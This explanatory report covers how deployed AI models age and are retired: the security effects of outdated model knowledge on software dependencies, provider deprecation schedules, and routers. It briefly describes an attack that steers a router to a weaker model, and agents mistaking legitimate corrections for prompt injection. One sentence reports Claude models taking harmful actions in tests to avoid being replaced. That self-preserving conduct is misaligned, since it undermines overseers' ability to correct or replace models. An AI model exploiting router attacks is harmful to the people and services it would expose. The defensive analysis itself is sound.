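General-purpose models might also age more slowly than small classifiers because they have learned about far more than one type of attack. *Moirae* (2026) used language models to judge whether Android apps were malicious, without training them for the task. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of CL-Malware, a detector trained on older apps, fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026), a similar system, kept its F1 score above 0.84 over five years.

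Neither result shows that language models resist ageing, because the newest apps in these comparisons date from 2021. Any language model capable of this work in 2026 has almost certainly learned from text written since then, perhaps including descriptions of the same malware. CL-Malware had no such advantage. A fair test would use apps that appeared after the language model's knowledge cutoff. Moirae also missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, although its paper attributes this to malicious behaviour that never appeared while the system was running the apps. The two papers also report different accuracies for CL-Malware on the 2021 apps, 62% in one and 71% in the other.

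Lee and colleagues' study of domain names included a language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that they had trained for the task. Its error rates hardly changed from 2020 to 2025, but they were high throughout, at about 20% for false alarms and 19% for misses. The published rates for the last three years rise in exactly equal steps, to six decimal places, for both kinds of error. Measured rates would rarely do that, so the apparent stability is weak evidence.

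Classifiers have no typical lifespan that a provider could use to set a retirement date, because how fast they lose accuracy depends on what the inputs are and how hard someone is working to change them. Drebin lost much of its accuracy in its second year, while Piet and colleagues' detector still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks after nine months. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps.

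The retailer could use this method to measure how quickly its own agent loses accuracy. It would save each month's refund claims, record which ones later proved false, and run them all through the same snapshot with the same instructions. It would have to wait to test the most recent months' claims, because a false claim may not be discovered until a warehouse counts its returns.

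## Outdated knowledge and vulnerable code

The retailer's programmers may well use a coding assistant. If it runs on a snapshot as old as the refund agent's, it may recommend an old version of third-party code, which can cause a security problem even if nobody attacks the assistant.

### How an old flaw gets into a new program

Programmers build much of their software from *libraries*, packages of ready-made code that they download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Each library comes out in numbered versions, and the libraries a program needs are its *dependencies*. A known flaw can get into a new program as follows:

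1. A model's training data contains many files that use one version of a library, so the model learns to write that version number next to the library's name.
2. Somebody finds a flaw in that version and publishes it as a CVE. The library's developers usually release a fixed version.
3. A programmer asks the model for code, and the model still recommends the old version.
4. The programmer installs it, and no error message appears.

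*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model recommended version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, a Python encryption library. That version installs normally but has seven known CVEs.

The case for retiring an older model depends partly on when the flaw became public. If that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model couldn't have learned about it, but a newer model might have. If it happened before the cutoff, the old model recommended the vulnerable version despite having had a chance to learn about the flaw, and a newer model could easily do the same.

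### What ten models recommended

Wang and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. In the main test, they asked each model to write a version number beside every library its code used. They then looked up those versions in a February 2026 database of known vulnerabilities.

Depending on the model, between 36.70% and 55.70% of the tasks included at least one version with a known CVE. Most of the vulnerable versions (63% to 75%) had a high- or critical-severity flaw. The models also tended to choose the same versions. When they named a version of `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, they chose 2.31.0 about 75% of the time, although the library has more than 50 published versions.

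The median version chosen was already 9 to 31 months old at the model's training cutoff. Wang and colleagues think this is because a popular version accumulates years of tutorials and project files, while a recent one has hardly any. Training on newer text adds some examples of the new version, but the old examples usually remain.

The percentages probably overstate the danger in ordinary code. Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one CVE, and a program may never use the vulnerable part of a library. Many of the old versions also failed to install, often because they needed a component that recent Python releases no longer include.

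Depending on the model, between 7.6% and 26.3% of tasks had a vulnerable library version and passed a check that the libraries installed and matched the code. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate because more of its code passed the check, even though its overall exposure was the second lowest. A model that gets better at writing installable code can therefore put more vulnerable code into use.

### Whether a later cutoff helps

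Between 72% and 91% of the CVEs, depending on the model, were public before that model's cutoff, so a lack of recent training data can't be the main cause. To avoid vulnerable versions, a model would have to connect a version number with the right CVE record while writing code, and the models rarely seem to do this.

The share of CVEs that became public before the cutoff is a poor way to compare models, however, because a later cutoff raises it automatically. Suppose two models, one with a cutoff at the end of 2024 and the other at the end of 2025, recommend the same versions, which have ten CVEs in total. If six were public by the first cutoff and nine by the second, the share would be 60% for the first model and 90% for the second, but their users would face the same ten flaws. Comparing how often each model's code contained a vulnerable version is more useful. In the table, an asterisk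 marks a cutoff that Wang and colleagues obtained by asking the model.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Tasks with a known CVE | Library versions with a known CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | April 2024* | 55.7% | 45.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | June 2024* | 52.1% | 45.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | August 2024 | 51.7% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024* | 51.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024* | 36.7% | 32.9% |
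| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 50.7% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | 50.5% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | May 2025* | 54.0% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 46.2% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026* | 50.4% | 40.4% |

Qwen3-30B is a special case because it gave a version number for only 27% of the libraries it used. Among the other nine models, those with later cutoffs had slightly fewer exposed tasks, but the difference between the earliest and latest cutoffs, 21 months apart, is only about five percentage points. Some of that difference is because Kimi-K2.5 used more libraries, which gave it more chances to include a vulnerable one. The last column adjusts for this and shows no steady improvement with later cutoffs. The table can't isolate the effect of the cutoff because the models differ in many other ways, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect.

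Qwen3.5-397B had the latest stated cutoff, January 2026, and the longest lag, 31 months. The exact lag is doubtful because the cutoff date came from the model itself. It is only a few weeks before the model's mid-February release, which seems too short to train and test a model of that size. If the real cutoff was a year earlier, the lag would be 19 months. In either case, the median software version it recommended dated from June 2023, just one month before Kimi-K2.5's, although the two models' stated cutoffs were very different.

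### Versions that the models did not choose

Version 6.0.1 of Django, a toolkit for building websites, is the most common vulnerable version in the results, appearing 400 times across all ten models. This is odd, because Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the cutoffs of nine of the models. One of the nine is GPT-5.4, but Wang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that it never named a version released after its cutoff.

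The likely explanation is how the paper handled missing version numbers. If a model named a library without a version, the paper filled in the latest release as of February 2026 and counted any CVE in that release towards the model's total. Most of the 400 Django entries are therefore probably cases where the model didn't specify a version.

This has a large effect on a second test, in which the models wrote a separate list of dependencies and often left out the versions. GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6.45% of its 2,728 library uses, or about 176, yet 281 of its 1,000 tasks counted as exposed. Even if all 176 versions were vulnerable and each belonged to a different task, at least 105 tasks counted as exposed only because of versions that the researchers filled in.

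The effect on the main test is smaller for models that nearly always gave a version. GPT-5.4 omitted the version for about 115 library uses, so its own choices exposed somewhere between 34.7% and 46.2% of the tasks. Qwen3-30B usually omitted the version, so its total is weak evidence of the model's own choices. The range of 36.70% to 55.70% therefore describes the code as it would have been installed in February 2026, and only part of that exposure comes from what the models remembered.

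The main conclusion probably still holds, because the Django entries make up only about 6% of the 6,378 vulnerable entries in the main test. The Django entries also show that even the newest version of a library can have known flaws.

### Safety instructions and lists of safe versions

Wang and colleagues then told the models to avoid versions with known CVEs, but this hardly helped. The share of exposed tasks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points for any model and rose for four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it went from 50.5% to 54.8%.

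Specifying a version of each library in the request worked much better. The researchers looked up these versions in advance, choosing the most recent one without a known CVE or, where none existed, the one with the fewest. This reduced exposure to between 10.9% and 27.6% of the tasks. For Kimi-K2.5, exposure fell by 33 percentage points, more than switching to any other model in the table would have achieved.

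Some exposure remained because about 9% of the libraries had no version without a known CVE, and because the models added libraries that weren't on the list. Giving the models documentation for each version made little further difference to security.

On a separate set of programming tasks, the list also raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs that passed their tests from 7% to 46%. GPT-5.4's pass rate did not improve, going from 49% to 47%, but its exposure to known flaws still fell from 46.2% to 10.9%.

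### Agents that can look up a version

The models in that study worked from memory, but a coding agent can search a package registry before it chooses a version. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested whether agents do so. They gave 60 programming tasks, three times each, to Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Among the runs that used the expected library, Opus chose a version older than the latest release in 29% and DeepSeek in 39%.

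The results depended heavily on whether the agent looked up the version. Neither agent chose an old version from PyPI or npm, mostly because the programs that install those packages find the latest release automatically. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a project's code, has no such program. Both agents relied on memory there and chose an old version in all 30 runs. For one common component, they wrote version 4 when the latest was 7.0.1.

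With Maven, a system for Java libraries, Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and chose an old version in six. DeepSeek checked it in 14 runs and chose an old version in 19.

An old version isn't always vulnerable, and the agents sometimes had a good reason to choose one, such as when a project had to run on an old release of Java. Still, Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues.

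YUL, the tool they built, checks each dependency against the registry before the agent can save its file. If the version is old, YUL blocks the change and gives the agent the version to use. In a second round with YUL installed, it corrected 39 of Opus's 42 outdated version choices and 52 of DeepSeek's 54.

DeepSeek sometimes treated these corrections as a possible prompt injection because they mentioned releases newer than its training data. This happened in 9 of the 30 GitHub Actions runs with the tool, and in one of them the model rejected version 7 as nonexistent. Opus accepted the same corrections as legitimate. Claude Code instructs its model to treat such messages as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode passed them on without explaining their origin. A model with outdated knowledge may therefore reject the information it needs unless the surrounding software identifies the source.

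Agents also choose vulnerable versions in real projects, though much less often than in Wang and colleagues' tests. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version already known to be vulnerable 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version existed for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

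These rates are lower partly because Singla and colleagues counted individual dependencies instead of whole tasks and didn't limit their study to libraries with past CVEs. The agents and people may have been doing different kinds of work. Overall, the agents' changes introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people's changes fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

Most changes agents propose don't involve choosing a new dependency. Twist and Zhang (2025) found in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* that only 1.3% of agent-authored pull requests added one.

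### Functions that have changed

Library developers also rename, change and remove functions. A model that learned the old functions may write code that fails with the new version. This can become a security problem, because the easiest way to make the code run may be to install the old, vulnerable version of the library.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) used 29 versions of three Python libraries to compare how well models knew functions that had changed and functions that had stayed the same. Newer models generally did better, though some did worse than their predecessors. When asked to name changed functions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, from a description, GPT-4.1 got 60% right, GPT-5 53%, GPT-5.1 55%, GPT-5.4 86% and GPT-5.5 84%. A company that moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would have had a model that knew less about these changes.

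Even the best models did worse on changed functions. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on stable functions and 86.1% on changed ones. The gap was wider for newer library versions, and Cipollone and colleagues found that closeness to the models' cutoffs didn't explain this. Telling a model which version the program used made no measurable difference, but describing the function it needed raised its score by 10 to 20 points.

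*Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) reports similar evidence from a test with Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. Four models whose training data covered all three tested versions still scored only 0.51 to 0.67 out of 1.

Current documentation can make a much larger difference than a newer model. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) tested Google's models on 117 requests for code that uses the company's Gemini service. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old programming kits. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 6.8% of the tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. With a short guide and access to the current documentation, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.6%, according to Google's summary of the work.

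The older Gemini 2.5 models improved far less with the same help. This is a good argument for newer models, because an old snapshot may be unable to make full use of the information that would correct it. The tests cover only Google's own products. Outdated knowledge also affects retirement directly, because a coding agent can write a new program that depends on a model its provider is about to switch off. Google warns developers that these agents often suggest deprecated models, such as Gemini 1.5.

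Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, also found that older models often wrote code that didn't run even when given documentation. They tested eleven, including GPT-4o-mini, on 270 library changes that most of the models had probably never seen in training. With a short notice about the change, about 75% of the programs used the new form, and 43% of those ran. Full documentation raised that 43% to 66%. Prompting the models to reason through the change or check their own code raised the share that ran by another 11 points.

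### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes recommend software libraries that don't exist. Anyone can then publish malware under that name for the next person who follows the recommendation. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a well-known 2024 test of this problem on five newer models, which produced 199,840 answers.

In the new test, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. The best model in the 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, and commercial models averaged 5.2%, so the best commercial models have hardly improved. Open-weight models improved more, from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in the new test, although a single leading model may not represent the smaller ones that many companies run. A company's newer model was not always better, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did better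 than the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so switching provider would not avoid those. Few of the invented names have become dangerous so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those contained malware. Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

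A tool like YUL stops an agent from using a package name that isn't in the registry. But once an attacker registers the name, it passes that check, so the retailer would also need a service that looks for malicious packages.

### Advice based on an old CVE record

A model can also give wrong advice about a flaw that was in its training data. The organisations that maintain CVE records revise them, for example after learning that a flaw affects more versions than they first thought. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 of over 200,000 records from the past decade have changed. A model trained on the earlier text might tell the retailer that its version is safe when the current record lists it as vulnerable.

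Zhou and colleagues collected 1,260 pairs of old and revised records. They built a system that finds the current record and gives it to the model, and trained the model to prefer revised records to old ones. Together, these steps raised their score for correct answers from 0.49 to 0.76. This doesn't show whether newer models do better unaided. A newer model could have learned revisions made before its cutoff, but it may also have learned the earlier text, and it won't have learned later revisions.

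### What a lookup can do that a newer model may not

*Retrieval* means finding current information and adding it to the model's input. It helps because registries and CVE databases change far more often than models do. Zhou and colleagues describe the CVE database as changing by the hour. With retrieval, the model also doesn't have to recall which of many versions is safe, a task that even models with late cutoffs did badly. The model still has to follow the retrieved information, and older models do this less reliably.

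A *dependency scanner* compares the exact library versions in a project with a database of known vulnerabilities. It doesn't use the model, so it works equally well on code from an old model, a new model or a person. The retailer can run it every night to catch flaws that became public after the programmer installed the library, which even a perfectly informed model could not have warned about when it wrote the code.

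Scanners miss flaws that nobody has published. Many also run only after a programmer has submitted the code, and by then the vulnerable version may already have run on the programmer's computer. Some of the flaws they find can be fixed only by upgrading to a new major version, which often means rewriting code. In Singla and colleagues' data, 36.8% of the agents' vulnerable choices needed such an upgrade, compared with 12.9% of people's.

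If the retailer has to choose, it should add a version check and a scanner before it replaces the coding assistant. A newer model may still be worth having, especially if it uses documentation better, but retiring the old one doesn't change the code it has written. If the old model put `requests` 2.31.0 into a payment program last year, the program will still use that version after the provider switches the model off.

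## Who sets retirement dates, for what reasons, and what stays running

The retailer can stop using its snapshot at any time, but it can't keep using it for longer than the company hosting the model allows. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all publish the dates on which they withdraw models. If they chose these dates to limit security risk, the reasons they give or the order in which they retire models should reflect that.

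### Stages and notice periods

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists four stages: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. Anthropic fully supports active models. Legacy models get no further updates, and Anthropic may deprecate them later. When Anthropic deprecates a model, it sets a retirement date and recommends a replacement. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Claude Opus 3 got more than six months in 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has lasted between 60 and 62 days.

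OpenAI calls the stages of a model's life active, deprecated and shutdown. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models, while preview models may get about two weeks. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although neither model is a preview or a specialised variant, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period.

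Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a deprecation as the announcement that Google no longer supports a model and will soon shut it down. Since October 2026, Google has been redirecting requests for several deprecated models to newer ones instead of letting the requests fail. Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October, eight weeks after releasing it, and immediately began redirecting its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

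This keeps many applications running, but a name that seemed to identify a snapshot becomes an alias. A company that chose Gemini 2.5 Pro by name to avoid unexpected changes now gets answers from a model it may never have tested.

Google also sells its models through Google Cloud, under different rules. Google Cloud sets a model's retirement date after it releases the next stable version, and it closes the model to new users a month before that date.

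Microsoft's Foundry service offers models from many companies. In June 2026 Microsoft listed them as preview, generally available, legacy, deprecated or retired, and it gave most of OpenAI's models a retirement date well in advance. For example, GPT-5.5 was about two months old and had a retirement date ten months away.

The table gives recent examples from the developers' own services. For the two Gemini models, the end-of-service date is the day Google starts sending requests elsewhere.

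| Model | Notice given | End of service | Length of notice | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | 21 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | 17 months |
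| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | 2 months |

The retailer's agent has been running since mid-2025, which is already longer than many of these models will stay available. Anthropic has retired every Claude model it was selling then. If the agent runs on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, it will lose access to that model in less than six weeks.

Airia claims that providers stop fixing models once they deprecate them. Anthropic's definition of a legacy model and Google's definition of deprecation both suggest that something stops, but neither company explains what. A customer on a deprecated model should ask its provider whether guardrail updates stop.

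### From release to retirement

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has just completed this process. The date in its name is 29 September 2025. Anthropic deprecated it a year and a day later, on 30 September 2026, and named Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Customers then had 61 days to test the new model and change their software. Since 30 November, requests to Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service have returned an error.

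The replacement, Sonnet 5.5, was probably only two days old when the notice went out. Anthropic promises not to retire it before 28 September 2027, and it normally sets this date one year after a model's release. Customers therefore had no long public record of attacks on Sonnet 5.5 to consult, and outside testers had had just as little time to produce one.

Customers could also have moved to Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 5. Both had been out for longer, and moving to 4.6 may have required fewer changes. But Anthropic could retire Sonnet 4.6 as early as 17 February 2027, 11 weeks after Sonnet 4.5, and customers who chose it might then have had to repeat the process. A schedule like this gives customers a reason to choose the newest model even when an older one has a better record.

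Anthropic's earliest retirement dates limit how soon a model can be retired, but not how long it can stay active. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date on 15 October 2026 and was still active in early December.

OpenAI gives longer notice, but the replacement it recommends can change before the deadline. When OpenAI listed the coming shutdown of GPT-5 in August 2026, it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but would have to decide whether to repeat the tests on GPT-6.1 Sol, which might stay available longer.

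### How long models stay in service

These cases are fairly typical. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 on models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between different companies' models. The median model was 11 months old when its developer announced its retirement and 16 months old when service ended.

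By the time developers announced a model's retirement, its share of revenue on OpenRouter had fallen to about a fortieth of its peak. A leading model's share halved within about 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in its first year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

A small share can still mean a lot of use, though, because the market grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year. Revenue on OpenRouter from the median leading model still on sale after a year was only 8% lower than before, and prices rarely changed. Under a narrower definition of a leading model, the drop was 39%. Someone with a working attack on a year-old snapshot may therefore have nearly as many applications to try it on as at the beginning. This may not hold elsewhere, because OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers' own sales.

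OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly once they have tested a model in their own systems. How quickly customers switch also depends on the task. A leading model lost half its share of programming work in about nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation didn't decline. A retailer that has spent months testing how its agent handles refunds would probably switch slowly too.

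Some models stay in service much longer than the median. OpenAI scheduled a GPT-4 snapshot from June 2023 to shut down in October 2026, at 40 months old, compared with two months for Gemini 4 Argon. Such a large gap is hard to explain if providers retire models because they become dangerous at a certain age.

Within the GPT-5 family, Microsoft's June schedule gave GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about 18 months each, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only 12. Microsoft therefore planned to retire GPT-5.2 in December 2026 and keep the older GPT-5.1 until May 2027. A change in Microsoft's policy would explain this much better than a difference in security.

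### The reasons providers give

Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* adds that the cost of keeping old models available rises roughly in line with the number served. Even a rarely used model needs computers ready to run it.

Google gave a similar reason in September 2026, when it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before. It said it wanted enough capacity for both old and new applications. It also said that the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice, but it deprecated two of them about six weeks later.

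In September 2025, OpenAI cited declining use as a reason for retiring models. In April 2026, it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. Databricks, a cloud company that resells access to other developers' models, considers how popular a model is, how much customers depend on it, and whether a suitable replacement exists (*AI models maintenance policy*).

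None of these companies says that it retires models because they become easier to attack with age. OpenAI comes closest. It allows shorter notice when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", which would let it withdraw a model quickly after discovering a serious weakness. But this exception is for problems that OpenAI has found, and isn't a reason for the normal schedule.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, describes its newer models as "safer and more capable". That is a reason to recommend upgrading, but it is not evidence that the older models have become less safe.

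Providers may have security reasons that they don't publish, since a company is unlikely to want to announce that a model its customers will use for another two months is easy to break. Retiring models can also help security indirectly. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out that every extra model needs its own evaluation and safety monitoring. A security team with five models can presumably test each one more often than a team with twenty. This benefit depends on how many models the provider runs, so retiring a new model that nobody used would help just as much.

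### What researchers and users lose

When a provider retires a model, researchers can no longer experiment on it, which makes it harder to find out whether models become less secure with age. Under OpenAI's schedules, only two of the ten GPT versions that Liu and colleagues compared remain, and both will be retired on 14 January 2027. After that, researchers without special access won't be able to try new attacks on any of the ten.

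Users can also lose something when a model is retired, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days, and that OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back after users objected. OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's style of conversation.

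On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. Some of them objected that the newer model, GPT-5.2, felt different, partly because of safety guardrails OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and discourage people from forming close relationships with the chatbot.

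Wu collected 61,846 public posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Many people wrote about their relationship with GPT-4o, but they also questioned whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI had made the decision fairly. Wu concludes that users don't necessarily see a newer version as a replacement for an older one. People who liked the change had little reason to use the hashtag, so the posts can't show how common these views were.

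Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts, and OpenAI will shut that model down on 14 January too. Anyone who wants to check the classification after that will probably have to use a different model, and won't know whether any difference in the results comes from the method or the model.

Safety did come up in the dispute over GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update because it made the model too flattering, and it later said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. Wu also reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in a since-deleted post. These concerns were about how the model behaved toward users, not about attackers, and they applied to GPT-4o as much when it was new as when it was old.

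Anthropic says that retiring models can create risks to safety and to the models' welfare. In commitments published in November 2025, it explained the safety risk: in some of its tests, Claude models that faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object took harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Anthropic is uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but it takes some inexpensive precautions in case they do.

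Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also conducts "retirement interviews", in which it asks a model about its deployment and any preferences it has about its retirement or future models. Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview can bias the answers.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. After retiring it in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and to developers who asked for access. The model's interview answers included a wish to keep sharing its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review each essay before posting it but don't edit it.

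Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3, one of its oldest models, which dates from early 2024, and has since retired several newer ones. It evidently didn't consider the model's age dangerous enough to end public access. Anthropic also hopes to make its other past models available again one day. If it does, those models will be unchanged, and attackers will be able to use whatever they have learned in the meantime against them.

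### What official guidance asks for

Governments and standards bodies want organisations to plan for the end of an AI system's life, but their main guidance on AI security sets no maximum age for a model.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, NIST asks organisations to have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely and without creating new risks. It also asks them to decide who has the authority to switch off a system whose results no longer match its intended use. The trigger is the system's behaviour rather than its age, so a three-year-old model that still does its job would meet the framework's expectations. A model that had started approving false refunds would not, even if it were only three months old.

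The British government's 2025 code of practice on the cyber security of AI says more specifically that developers should provide security updates where they can, and have a plan for dealing with risks when they can't. The second requirement suits a snapshot particularly well. The code also asks developers and operators to watch for sudden or gradual changes in a system's behaviour that could affect security.

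Under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. They should also help customers assess changes, for instance by offering early access or letting them choose which version to use. Google's automatic routing fits poorly with this advice, because a customer who misses the announcement gets a new model without having tested it. The code also recommends that organisations securely dispose of the relevant data and configuration details when they decommission a system. For the retailer, these would include stored customer messages and any passwords or keys that let the agent issue refunds.

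The European standards organisation ETSI based its own standard on the British code, and it follows the same approach.

The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners lists data drift as one of three main risks to AI data security, along with weaknesses in the data supply chain and deliberately corrupted data. The guidance lets the interval between updates depend on the system, so a company could follow it by updating a guardrail every week and keeping the same main model for two years.

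A provider's retirement date therefore goes beyond what this guidance asks for. It may help a customer who never tests anything, because it eventually forces a change. But meeting the deadline doesn't satisfy the guidance, because the retailer could move to each new model on time and still have no procedure for switching off an agent that has gone wrong.

### Other hosts and later dates

When a developer retires a model, the same snapshot may still be available from another company. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on its own service in June 2026, while Databricks served it until October. Amazon's Bedrock service and one version of Claude on Google Cloud also have their own retirement dates.

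The table compares OpenAI's dates with those on Microsoft's June 2026 schedule.

| Model | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August and November 2024 versions) | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 | 16 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 | 15 May 2027 |

Microsoft planned to retire three of these models earlier than OpenAI did and two later. If the dates reflected how dangerous each snapshot had become, they should roughly match, since the weights are the same.

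Customers with special arrangements can keep a model for longer. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Under Microsoft's schedule, companies that have *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means training it further on their own data, can keep using the result until October 2027, more than three years after the release of the version they started from. Databricks ended pay-as-you-go access to the largest Llama 2 model in October 2024, but customers who reserved capacity could run it until February 2026.

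Retirement dates can differ even within one company. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user of Google's developer forum pointed out that one Google service planned to retire the model on 20 October 2026, while another had announced no date. Dates can also change. In September 2026, Google Cloud postponed the retirement of an image model by more than five months, from October 2026 to March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

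Customers sometimes need the extra time for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a post on another Google forum, a company with a family wellness app wrote that it had to process its data in Canada. The recommended replacements seemed to run only in the United States, in the European Union or on Google's global network. Meeting the retirement date could have meant breaking the company's own privacy requirement.

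A company can also remove a model from one product and keep it in another. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, business customers could still use it in custom versions of the chatbot until April (OpenAI), and developers can use it in their own software until January 2027. An attacker can't reach every copy, but a customer of another company's chatbot may be using GPT-4o without knowing it.

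### Routers and older models

Some services use a *router*, software that picks which of several models will answer each message. OpenAI introduced one in ChatGPT with GPT-5. In September 2025, as Wu describes, OpenAI also began using the router as a safeguard, sending some sensitive conversations to a model it thought would handle them better than the one the user had selected.

A router can also weaken security. In August 2025 the security company Adversa AI reported that an attacker could influence the GPT-5 router to have a weaker or older model answer a harmful request. An attack that GPT-5 itself would have resisted might then succeed.

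This is one of the better security arguments for retiring old models. If attackers can influence which model the router picks, the service may be nearly as easy to break as its weakest model. Removing that model fixes the problem, but adding a stronger one alongside it doesn't. The provider should still choose which models to remove by how well they resist attacks rather than by age, because the weakest may be a small one released last month.

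The retailer may have built a simple router of its own, since many applications switch to a backup model when the main one is busy or fails. If the retailer upgrades the main model but forgets the backup, an attacker might reach the older model just by waiting until the main one is busy. The retailer should test both models and check that the backup has the same refund limit and filters.

### Copies that no provider can retire

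A provider can switch off a model on its own servers, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Microsoft scheduled DeepSeek-R1 for retirement on 13 August 2026. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it after that date, including to attack other models, as Hagendorff and colleagues did in their experiments.

In June, many of the open-weight models on Microsoft's list, such as Llama 3.3 and Phi-4, had no retirement date. A company that runs one of these models itself has to decide when, if ever, to retire it.

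It also has to patch the software that runs the model, such as vLLM. Staff may put this off when an old model still works well, because they worry that upgrading the server will break something.

Removing open-weight models from many products could be slow. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record reported that month that the companies like these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs consider their use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

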